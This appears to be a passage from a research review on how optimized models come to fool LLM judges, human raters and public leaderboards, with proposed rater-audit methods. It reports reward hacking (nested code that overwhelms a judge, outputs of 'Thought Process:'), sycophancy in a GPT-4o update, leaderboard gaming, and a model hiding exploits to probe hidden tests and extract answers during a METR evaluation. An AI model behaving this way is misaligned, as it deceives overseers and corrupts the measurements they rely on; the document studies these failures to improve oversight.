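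The rubric study contains a similar warning. Medical and science experts graded about 3,200 criteria in each subject, and Mahmoud and colleagues scored the judges against those grades, averaging the F1 scores for passes and fails. The strong judge scored about 80 in both subjects, the same as the panel members, and the weak judge scored 76.3 and 74.5. A gap of four to six points hardly suggests that the weak judge's new credits would become mostly wrong while the strong judge's would not. The graded answers came from GPT-4 models, so the comparison didn't test how the judges would handle a policy trained against them.

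Agents can also find errors that the judge's test set did not contain. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tests AI assistants that use phone apps such as email and a calendar. A program checks the assistant's actions, and a language model checks any free text. When the researchers used this system as a reward, an agent learned to answer search questions with long strings of nested code that contained no answer. The code overwhelmed the judge, which approved it. A check on the message's style stopped the exploit. The published system agrees with human labels on 98% of 450 runs, but Froger and colleagues don't report the agreement rate for the version that the agent exploited.

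A policy may also fool the evaluator researchers use as the reference. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), judges that reasoned before giving a verdict produced better policies than judges that did not. But with enough training, a Llama-3.1-8B policy learned patterns that fooled much stronger judges, including GPT-4.1. According to Gupta and Joshi, its outputs also fooled the study's gold-standard judge and reached an 89.6% win rate on a creative-writing test.

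When the training judge and the reference share errors, they agree with each other, so the measured error stays low while the real error grows. This could explain the flat line for the strong judge in the rubric study. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that the panel may share errors with the judges it checked.

There is also evidence that judges' errors need not grow during training. Gupta and Joshi describe a run that used faulty tests for short Python programs, and wrong programs that passed did not become more common over 800 steps. They still regard rising error during training as a hypothesis for checkers that compare outputs with a trusted answer. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that training tolerates erroneous rewards, but it evaluates the trained policies with a stronger judge, so it too could miss errors that both judges make.

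### From judges to people

Some reasons to expect the same effect in people are mathematical and apply to any kind of evaluator. The commit-first ceiling applies to a person who answers before reading the policy's answer. On Wen and colleagues' two-option questions, raters approved 70.2% of wrong answers after the policy was trained with the general reward. A rater who picked an option by coin flip before reading the argument would have approved 50% of them, but would also have rejected half of the right answers.

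The raters' false positive rate in that setup rose by 23.5 percentage points, and the rate for Zhou's judge rose by 25.5. The similar size is probably a coincidence because the tasks and algorithms were so different, but both rates rose with little change in either policy's accuracy. Many of the judges' errors are also ones that a hurried person could make, such as crediting an answer that covers only one of two required points. Tidy solutions with one arithmetic slip resemble the sneaky solutions that Kirchner and colleagues' contractors found hard to judge.

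Other exploits would not work on people. A person would reject the nested code in the phone-assistant test at a glance, and would not be fooled by the empty responses that *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested on judges. Gupta and Joshi report that when one policy trained against a judge with this weakness, 94% of its outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:". A judge's verdicts can also change drastically with the wording of its instructions. On the same 1,920 programs, a Llama judge understated success by 0.11 under strict instructions and overstated it by 0.72 under lenient ones.

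A policy also gets far more feedback from a judge than from people. The medical runs in the rubric study used 16 answers per question and five passes through the data, so a single unchanging judge graded about a million answers. Ziegler and colleagues had at most 60,000 human comparisons. A policy can therefore find much rarer errors in a judge than in a group of raters, and people are least likely to share those rare errors.

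Zhou's comparison of judges suggests that errors partly carry over from the judge used in training to other judges. Training against Qwen3-4B raised the false positive rate by 25 points for that judge, 20 for a larger Qwen model, 15 for Gemma and 9 for Llama. People may differ from Qwen more than Llama does, so the errors may carry over to them even less.

Neither Zhou nor Mahmoud and colleagues showed people the trained policies' outputs, which would directly test whether those outputs fool them. The 581 wrong math answers that all three of Zhou's judges accepted would suit this test. They might well fool raters as hurried as Kirchner and colleagues' contractors, but almost nobody with time to redo the arithmetic.

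## Evidence from deployed chatbots and public leaderboards

Companies show their models to far more people than any laboratory study does, and those people's reactions influence both training and the choice of which model to release. Most of them are users who press a thumbs-up button or visitors to a public website who vote for the answer they like better, rather than paid raters. Nobody instructs them, audits their work or asks them whether an answer is correct, although they usually wrote the prompt and so know what they wanted. These cases also lack a control group, so more than one explanation usually fits the outcome.

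### The GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. OpenAI withdrew it within days.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains ChatGPT on a weighted mix of reward signals for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

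Changing the weights of the reward signals can have this effect even if the signals themselves stay the same. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point below a frank one on the primary signal and 1.5 points above it on user feedback. If user feedback has 20% of the weight, flattery lowers the total reward by 0.5 points and training makes it rarer. If user feedback has 50% of the weight, flattery raises the total by 0.25 points and becomes more common.

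Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of prompts, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small share of users while the rest kept the old one, and the users who got the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

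The A/B test was a weak check on the new reward signal because both relied on users' approval. If users click thumbs-up on flattery, a policy that has learned to flatter them will do well in the test too. Among the evaluators OpenAI describes, only the expert testers judged the model by a standard other than user approval, and their complaints were vague.

By Sunday, April 27, after two days of monitoring, OpenAI had recognized a problem with the model. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. It has since promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let problems with model behavior block a launch, even when A/B results look good.

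In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published that week, OpenAI attributed the sycophancy to relying too much on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up records only a user's first reaction, and someone who enjoys being told that a risky plan is brilliant may regret it a month later. OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much the thumbs signal contributed. The update also changed how the model used fresher data and memory, and OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it published no rates of sycophantic answers before and after the update and no results for a version trained without the new signal. The episode is consistent with Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that models become more sycophantic when people rate answers to their own prompts, but it doesn't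 test that conjecture.

Whether the users made an error is also debatable, because they may have accurately reported that they liked the answers. Their approval counts as an error only against some other standard, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave and discourages sycophancy.

### What voters on Chatbot Arena reward

Chatbot Arena ranks chatbots by fitting the Bradley–Terry model to its visitors' votes. On its scoring scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. Its operators have published under the names LMSYS, LMArena and Arena.

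*Does style matter?* (LMSYS, 2024) estimated how much of a model's score came from the length and formatting of its answers. It added terms to the Bradley–Terry formula for differences between the two answers in length, headers, lists and bold text, so that each model's score excluded the estimated effect of these features. It measured the length difference relative to the answers' combined length, because 20 extra words matter more in a 20-word answer than in a 500-word one.

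Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249. An answer one unit longer on the normalized length scale has about 1.28 times the odds of winning, so it would win an otherwise even contest 56% of the time. The coefficients for lists, headers and bold text were between 0.019 and 0.031. They were two to four times larger when the formula left out length, so part of the apparent appeal of formatting came from formatted answers being longer.

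The correction moved some models a long way.

| Model | Rank by votes | Rank after correcting for length and formatting |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |

The ranks of GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini do not prove that anyone tuned them for votes. Longer answers can also be better, for instance when they show the steps of a calculation, and correcting for length then removes some real quality. LMSYS acknowledged this and said it hoped to run randomized trials.

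LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to tone, using a language model to sort answers from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. After the correction for length and formatting, the coefficient for a very positive tone was only 0.029, compared with 0.238 for length, so much of the raw advantage probably came from other features of the answers or from the models that wrote them. The number of emojis had almost no effect of its own. Very negative answers beat merely negative ones, which LMArena attributes to prompts such as "Roast me".

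Language models used as judges may favor length more than Chatbot Arena voters do. AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which a language model compares each answer with a baseline model's answer. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) estimates what the judge would prefer if both answers had the same length. This correction raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. Because the voters also favor length, the higher correlation is evidence that the judge agrees more closely with people, not that it is more accurate.

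Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a competing leaderboard based on its users' choices. This leaderboard also adjusts for the time an answer takes to load, which has nothing to do with the answer's content.

These corrections estimate how much style sways voters, but not how often voters choose a wrong answer over a right one. Surge AI, a company that sells human ratings, tried to measure this by rereading 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. The company has a commercial interest in showing that volunteers are unreliable. Voters can also declare a tie or reject both answers, so this rate does not mean that they do worse than choosing at random.

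### The experimental Llama 4

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised that an "experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on the leaderboard, putting it in second place. Meta did not release that version. The version that the public could download ranked 32nd when the leaderboard's operators added it, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

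The leaderboard's operators said that Meta should have made clear that it had customized the experimental model "to optimize for human preference". They published more than 2,000 of its contests, in which it consistently gave long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. Their rules had not specifically forbidden customized versions, as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out, and Meta had put the word "Experimental" in the model's name. The operators then tightened the rules.

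Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, later confirmed that his team had tuned for the leaderboard. In a podcast excerpt republished by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), he said it was "relatively easy" to tune a version of Maverick that could be "way at the top", and that the released version had not been tuned this way. The Decoder reported that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

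This is the clearest public example of a developer optimizing a model for voters, but the drop from second place to 32nd is a poor measure of voter error. Scores in the middle of the table are close together, so a small change in score can move a model many places. The two versions may also have differed in ways other than the tuning. Meta said that early deployments of the released model were unstable, which could have lowered the quality of its answers.

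Voters' known preferences explain only part of the gap. Correcting for length and formatting moved the experimental model from second place to fifth, still far above the released version. Correcting for tone lowered it further. The rest of its advantage could come from style features that no correction covers, or from answers that were better for casual conversation. A developer who trains against a corrected leaderboard also has a reason to find whatever the correction leaves out.

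*From Lists to Emojis*, a 2025 computational linguistics conference paper, found that biasing less than 1% of the data was enough to introduce a significant format bias in preference learning.

### Submitting many variants

Developers can also raise their leaderboard scores without training on votes, by privately submitting several variants of a model and releasing only the one that scores best. This is best-of-n applied to whole models. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Meta tested 27 private variants on the site in the run-up to Llama 4, and that Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. Several of these researchers work at Cohere, which competes with Meta and Google.

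Choosing the best of many variants raises the published score, both because some variants get lucky votes and because some appeal more to voters. To measure the effect of luck, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

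In its published reply, Arena disputed the size of the effect, pointing out that the confidence intervals of the two identical copies overlap, so a 17-point gap is ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer can exploit this noise by publishing the higher score. With intervals of about ±20 points, each score has a standard error of about 10. The best of 27 identical variants would then score about 20 points too high on average, by the same arithmetic as the optimizer's curse. Twenty points corresponds to about three percentage points in win rate against an equal opponent. The gap between the two different versions was 38 points, about 2.2 standard errors, so it probably reflects a real difference in appeal as well as luck.

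Singh and colleagues found larger gains in simulations, but their figures are hard to rely on. They report a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. If the variants' scores are normally distributed, the first figure requires a standard deviation of about 65 points and the second about 27. Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily, and estimated the gain from luck at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

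Arena also argued that this gain disappears as new votes come in after release. It said that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, Arena would mark the model's score as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes. Fresh votes remove the effect of luck, but not an advantage that comes from appealing to tastes the voters share, because the new voters have the same tastes. Arena calls any lasting gain a real improvement in the model, which is true only if voters' preferences are a good measure of quality.

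Willison also objected to the operators' first response, which stressed that the site publishes scores only for models that developers release. He thought this did not address the incentive to submit dozens of variants and hide the weaker ones, and that hiding them also deprives the public of information. Singh and colleagues had recommended a permanent record of every score and a limit of perhaps three private variants at a time.

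The researchers also fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on mixtures with different shares of data from Chatbot Arena contests, then compared each version's answers with those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site.

| Share of training data from Chatbot Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
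| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while the knowledge score did not improve. Singh and colleagues regard this as overfitting to the site. Arena replied that the test used a language model as its judge instead of human votes, but the rankings that this judge, GPT-4o, gives on these prompts correlate closely with those from human votes. Still, the model may simply have learned to answer the kinds of question that visitors ask, which a multiple-choice test would hardly measure. The experiment therefore shows that the gains were specific to prompts like the site's, but does not show how much of them came from exploiting the judge's errors.

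### A measurement that depended on counting cheating

When a program scores a model's work, the model can exploit the program's errors in evaluation as well as in training. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, measures a model's *50% time horizon*, which is how long humans need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Programs score METR's software tasks, and METR counts an attempt as a failure if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids.

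METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. In one case, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The evaluation's result depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts.

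| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | outside the suite's reliable range |

The top of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. The estimates vary so much partly because the suite has few long tasks. According to The Decoder, only five of its 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, so changing the verdicts on a few long tasks can move the estimate greatly. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks.

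None of the three rules measures what the model could have done honestly. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can understate the model's ability, since it might have been able to solve the task without cheating, while counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Even the lowest estimate could be too high if some cheating went undetected. METR considered none of the figures robust. It used other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, along with the general trend, to conclude that the model was not far beyond its competitors.

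The case differs from the GPT-4o update because METR's score was not a training signal. The model may have learned to exploit automatic scorers during training on other tasks, but METR focused on capabilities and did not trace the source of the behavior. METR thinks the wording of prompts and task instructions can also change how often a model cheats. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post before publication, although METR says their review did not change its conclusions.

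METR was somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved, since OpenAI had caught and reported similar incidents inside the company. METR would worry more if a later model showed much less of this behavior, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. If so, METR's usual rule would count the undetected cheating as success.

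## Measuring rater accuracy on the outputs a policy ends up producing

METR could decide how to count GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating only in the cases it detected. A developer whose raters approve wrong answers usually gets no signal of the errors, and has to look for them by checking the raters' verdicts on the current policy's outputs.

### What agreement and validation sets leave out

Developers usually check raters by measuring how often they agree with one another and by mixing in questions with known answers. *Users as Annotators* (2025) lists both among the standard methods and notes that preferences often have no true label.

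Two raters' disagreement rate puts a lower limit on their average error rate. When they give opposite verdicts on whether an output is correct, exactly one of them is wrong, so if they disagree on 14% of outputs, their average error rate is at least 7%. It could be much higher, because the disagreement rate does not count outputs that both raters misjudge.

The earlier hard-prompts example shows how much rater agreement and rater error can diverge. Suppose two raters with the same habits judge each output independently. The middle column weights outputs by $e^{3 \times \text{approval}}$ and the last by $e^{10 \times \text{approval}}$, as before. Cohen's kappa measures agreement corrected for chance, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

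| | Base policy | Partly optimized | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy's accuracy | 5% | 26% | 45% |
| Agreement between raters | 90% | 87% | 86% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.02 |
| Raters' false positive rate | 14% | 56% | 90% |
| Raters' error rate | 13.5% | 43% | 51.5% |

Kappa rises while the error rate triples, then drops to almost zero because the raters approve nearly everything and would agree about as often by chance. A low kappa is not a reliable warning, since kappa also drops to almost zero on the easy prompts, where training made the policy right 99% of the time. Measured on a validation set of base-policy outputs, the raters' accuracy would be 86.5% at all three stages.

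Real raters are not independent, so average figures are less certain than the number of raters suggests. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider 1,000 raters who work in groups of 200 and give one verdict each. If verdicts within a group have a correlation of 0.1, the 1,000 verdicts carry as much information as 48 independent ones. The margin of error on an approval rate near 50% would then be about 14 points instead of 3. The 0.1 is illustrative, because nobody has measured this correlation among RLHF raters.

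Another check is whether a single rater is consistent over time and under different wordings of the question. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) gives the example of an annotator who rates the same correct explanation 89 one time and 15 another. Such a rater may have no stable preference to measure. Consistency doesn't establish accuracy, though, because a rater can make the same mistake every time.

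Researchers still rarely measure rater accuracy where it matters, on the outputs a policy ends up producing. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of evaluators for robot policies, records whether anyone has measured each evaluator's error on the attempts it judges in use. RoboArena, where people compare pairs of robot attempts, has such a measurement, but WorldGym, where a model judges the attempts, does not.

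### Auditing the current policy

An audit that tracks optimization has four steps:

1. At several points in training, draw outputs from the current policy on the same set of prompts.
2. Have the usual raters judge them under the usual time limit, without knowing which stage each output came from.
3. Get gold labels from a source that is stronger than the raters and plays no part in training.
4. Calculate the false positive and false negative rates at each stage, broken down by difficulty, type of output and reward-model score.

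Breaking down rater accuracy by score gives early warning because optimization makes high-scoring outputs more common. Suppose 10% of all base-policy outputs are wrong but approved, compared with 30% of those in the top tenth by score. A quantilizer that samples from that top tenth would then triple that share.

Researchers can group prompts by difficulty without gold labels. Zhou, Xu and colleagues found the same trends when they estimated difficulty without those labels.

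It helps to ask raters what they think is wrong with an output, as Recchia and colleagues did. A rater who rejects a flawed answer for a mistaken reason gets credit for a correct rejection but may well approve the same flaw in the next answer.

Measuring the false positive rate of a good policy takes many gold labels, because only wrong outputs count toward it. Estimating a rate near 50% to within five points, at 95% confidence, takes about 385 wrong outputs. If the policy is right 95% of the time, finding that many requires gold labels on about 7,700 outputs. Estimating the share of approved outputs that are wrong takes fewer. If raters approve 95% of right outputs and 50% of wrong ones, that share is 2.7%, and about 1,000 gold labels on approved outputs estimate it to within a point. This share measures how much bad work gets through, but it can stay low while raters become easier to fool.

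Every rate should be reported with its counts. Ray gives the numerator and denominator, and writes "N/A" when a test contains no outputs of the relevant kind. In Ray's tests, one checker of structured commands accepted none of 80 wrong commands, a perfect score, but it had failed to read any of them. Human raters can similarly reject an output because they ran out of time. Wen and colleagues counted "unsure" as a rejection on the question task, so a low false positive rate there could partly reflect raters giving up.

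Wrong gold labels distort the false positive rate most when the policy is good. Suppose the policy is right 95% of the time, raters approve 95% of its right outputs and 20% of its wrong ones, and the gold source mislabels 3% of the right outputs as wrong. More than a third of the outputs marked wrong are then actually right, and the measured false positive rate is 47% instead of 20%. Reference error rates well above 3% occur in practice. Gupta and Joshi cite studies that found errors in 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and in about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a collection of judgments on mathematical reasoning.

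A second expert should therefore recheck the outputs that raters approved and the gold source marked wrong. The audit may also have to drop some questions. Experts judged only 222 of Recchia and colleagues' 319 medical examples reliable enough to use. An audit should report how many questions it drops, because a policy may be able to persuade raters most easily on ambiguous ones.

### What old labels are worth

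Developers who already have gold labels for base-policy outputs can in principle reuse them through the reweighting identity, weighting each label by its output's density ratio. For best-of-n, OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* explains that samples from the base policy are enough to estimate the true objective after selection. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) gives the estimator, which comes from earlier work by Nakano and colleagues. The estimator takes $N$ outputs for a prompt, forms every group of $n$, and averages the true value of each group's top-scoring output.

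The same estimator works for rater error. If $e_i$ is 1 when the rater misjudges the output with the $i$-th lowest score and 0 otherwise, the estimated error rate under best-of-n is

$$\hat{E}_n = \sum_{i=n}^{N} \frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}\, e_i.$$

Four outputs form six pairs. Best-of-2 picks the higher-scoring output in each pair, so it picks the highest-scoring output in three pairs, the second in two, the third in one and the lowest in none. Their weights are therefore 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 and 0.

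The estimate is unbiased, but as $n$ grows it depends on a handful of labels near the top of the ranking. Statisticians measure this with the *effective sample size*. For weights $w_i$ that add up to 1, *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) gives it as

$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{1}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The effective sample size equals the number of labels when all weights are equal, and 1 when a single label has all the weight. Under best-of-n, the density ratio is $n\,U^{n-1}$, where $U$ is the output's score quantile under the base policy. This ratio averages 1 and its square averages $n^2/(2n-1)$, so each reweighted label is worth $(2n-1)/n^2$ of a label collected on best-of-n outputs.

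| Optimization | What 1,000 base-policy labels are worth | Base-policy labels needed to match 1,000 fresh ones |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-2 | 750 | 1,333 |
| Best-of-8 | 234 | 4,267 |
| Best-of-64 | 31 | 32,252 |
| Best-of-512 | 4 | about 256,000 |

Researchers can accept such losses in effective sample size when a model supplies the labels. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) applies this estimator to 8,192 responses per prompt, all scored by a gold reward model. At best-of-64, their effective sample size is about 254. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a gold reward model in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* because human preference data cost too much.

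When human experts check the raters, labeling new outputs from the optimized policy takes far less expert time than reweighting labels on base-policy outputs. To audit best-of-64, the developer draws 64 outputs for each of 1,000 prompts, scores all 64,000 with the reward model, and sends only the 1,000 winners to the raters and the experts. If an expert needs 50 minutes per output, about as long as the human reviewers compared with CriticGPT spent on each piece of code, this audit takes about 830 expert hours. An equally precise estimate from reweighted base-policy outputs takes about 27,000, because most of those hours go to outputs that would almost never win.

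After reinforcement learning, reweighting is often impractical. Best-of-n can multiply an output's probability by at most $n$, but training has no such limit. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that under fairly general conditions the method needs about $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$ samples and fails sharply with fewer. That is about 7 labels at 2 nats, but about 1.2 million at 14 nats, the KL divergence that one of Stiennon and colleagues' summarizers reached.

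The effective sample size can be high even when the reweighted estimate is wrong. Suppose the base policy produces a certain convincing error once in a million outputs, and training makes it 300,000 times as likely, or 30% of outputs. All other outputs become 0.7 times as likely. A set of 10,000 labeled base-policy outputs misses this error 99 times out of 100. When it does, all the weights in the set are equal, so the effective sample size is the full 10,000, but the reweighted estimate of the error's frequency is zero. The only clue is that the raw density ratios in the set average 0.7, when over all base-policy outputs they must average 1.

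### When the old mistakes disappear

Fresh outputs can mislead as well if a developer looks only at one overall figure. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, studied checkers that test one of two requirements, such as the layout of a mathematical answer but not its correctness. They measured each checker by its AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. If $q$ is the share of failures that already meet the checker's own requirement, then

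$$\mathrm{AUC} = (1-q)\,A_{\text{own}} + q\,A_{\text{cross}},$$

where $A_{\text{own}}$ compares successes with failures of that requirement and $A_{\text{cross}}$ compares them with the other failures. A layout checker cannot tell a correct answer from a wrong one with the same layout, so $A_{\text{cross}}$ is about one half.

On grade-school mathematics, the policy learned the layout during training, and $q$ rose from 0.16 to 0.96. The checker's AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.51, although the checker still ranked successes above layout failures more than 99% of the time. Even a perfect layout checker's AUC would have fallen to 0.52. Judging the checker by its overall AUC would therefore have led to the wrong conclusion that it had stopped working.

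Retraining a checker on the trained policy's outputs can make it less accurate. In a task about signal-processing programs for small heart monitors, the checker tested whether a program fitted the device's time and memory limits. Retraining it on the trained policy's outputs, with overall success as the label, lowered its AUC on its own requirement by between 0.09 and 0.48, depending on the setup. Correct labels did not always prevent this drop, because the policy's outputs contained too few violations to learn from. Adding an equal number of correctly labeled base-policy outputs kept the AUC at 1.000.

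Cieślak and Łubiński tested small models, and people probably do not forget how to spot a crash because they have not seen one lately. But the measurement problem also applies to human raters. If the trained policy no longer writes programs that crash, a fresh sample of its outputs cannot show whether raters would still catch one. This matters when the prompts or the policy change again. An audit should therefore include stored wrong outputs from earlier stages and report rater accuracy on them separately.

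Estimating $A_{\text{own}}$ from fresh samples takes many more labels as the old failures become rarer. A bound in the paper implies that an estimate within 0.1, with 95% confidence, takes about $438/(1-q)$ labeled failures. That is about 520 at $q = 0.16$ and about 11,000 at $q = 0.96$. Once the old failures are gone, fresh samples can't provide an estimate.

Error rates by type also stay valid longer than a single accuracy figure. If raters misjudge outputs of type $k$ at rate $e_k$, and that type makes up a share $s_k$ of the current outputs, their total error rate is $\sum_k s_k e_k$. The shares change during training, but if a program can sort outputs by type, the developer can update them without new verdicts from raters. The rates hold only while raters are equally likely to misjudge all outputs of a type. If some invented quotations are more convincing than others, optimization favors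 the convincing ones and $e_k$ for that type rises too, so the developer needs to recheck the rates regularly.

### Reporting protocols

Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting protocol for studies that train on automated checkers. Most of it also applies to human raters with small changes.

| Item in the protocol | Equivalent for human raters |
|---|---|
| Checker's identity, version and settings | Who the raters are, their instructions, time limit, pay and assistance |
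| False positive and false negative rates, with intervals, on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training | The same, with intervals that allow for raters and prompts that appear repeatedly |
| Whether errors are random or tied to features of the output | Which kinds of wrong output raters approve |
| Adversarial tests, and the share of invalid verdicts | Planted flaws, and the share of skipped, late or "unsure" verdicts |
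| A trusted score beside the training reward, at the best and final checkpoints | Gold labels beside both the raters' verdicts and the reward model's scores |
| Checked reference labels and released verdicts | The same, with anonymous rater identifiers |

The second item is the main one, and the others explain how to interpret the two rates. Items about the policy, such as using several model families and testing for contaminated benchmarks, stay as they are.

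A developer who audits ten checkpoints and releases the one with the lowest measured rater error will, on average, report too low an error rate, because the lowest measurement is probably low partly by chance (the optimizer's curse). Choosing the checkpoint with one set of prompts and measuring its rater error on another removes this bias.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's framework for human preference data covers the conditions under which people rate, which the protocol does not. They suggest looking for changes in preferences over a session, after a run of distressing prompts, or among many raters at once when a company changes its instructions. If preferences stay stable after accounting for the topic, the model version and the instructions, their hypothesis loses support. Outsiders can test only part of it, because the most direct test needs records of what each rater saw. The framework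 also contains no gold labels, so it can show that verdicts changed with working conditions but not which verdicts were wrong.

### Where no gold label exists

The error estimates described so far all require a way to distinguish right outputs from wrong ones. There is none for tasks above the rater ceiling for the best available experts, so an audit of those tasks measures only how far raters depart from experts.

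The audit can greatly underestimate how often raters are wrong. In the hard-prompts example, raters misjudge 51.5% of the fully trained policy's outputs. If the experts who supply the labels accept half of the convincing errors, the audit gives a rater error rate of about 30%. If they accept all of them, it gives about 8%, and the policy appears to be right almost every time.

Planted flaws can partly substitute for gold labels. An expert who cannot tell whether a long argument is right can still insert a known mistake, such as a reversed inequality or a deleted exception. If some raters see the original and others see the altered version, the difference in approval rates measures how much the flaw affects their verdicts. If raters approve 80% of the originals and 76% of the altered versions, that effect is small. The flaws should go into the current policy's outputs, because raters may miss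 a mistake in polished prose that they would catch in clumsy prose.

This test covers only the flaws that someone thought to plant, and that can matter a lot. In the first round of Ray's experiments with buggy checkers, between 51% and 89% of the test outputs, depending on the task, passed the buggy checker but failed a stricter one. Ray then kept those outputs and varied them further, and after one round the figure reached 100% in all three tasks. An audit of human raters could also build its next set of flaws from the ones that raters missed. This finds worse weaknesses than the first set, but it still doesn't show how often a policy would exploit them.

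Some answers can be checked later, when a forecast comes true or fails, a repair holds or breaks, or a proposed experiment gives a result. A developer who stores the raters' verdicts can then compare them with these outcomes. People mostly act on the answers they approve, so a rejected repair usually goes untried, and the outcomes can show how many approved answers were wrong but rarely how many rejected ones were right. The developer may also have trained the policy further by the time the outcomes arrive, and the error rate would then describe outputs the policy no longer produces.
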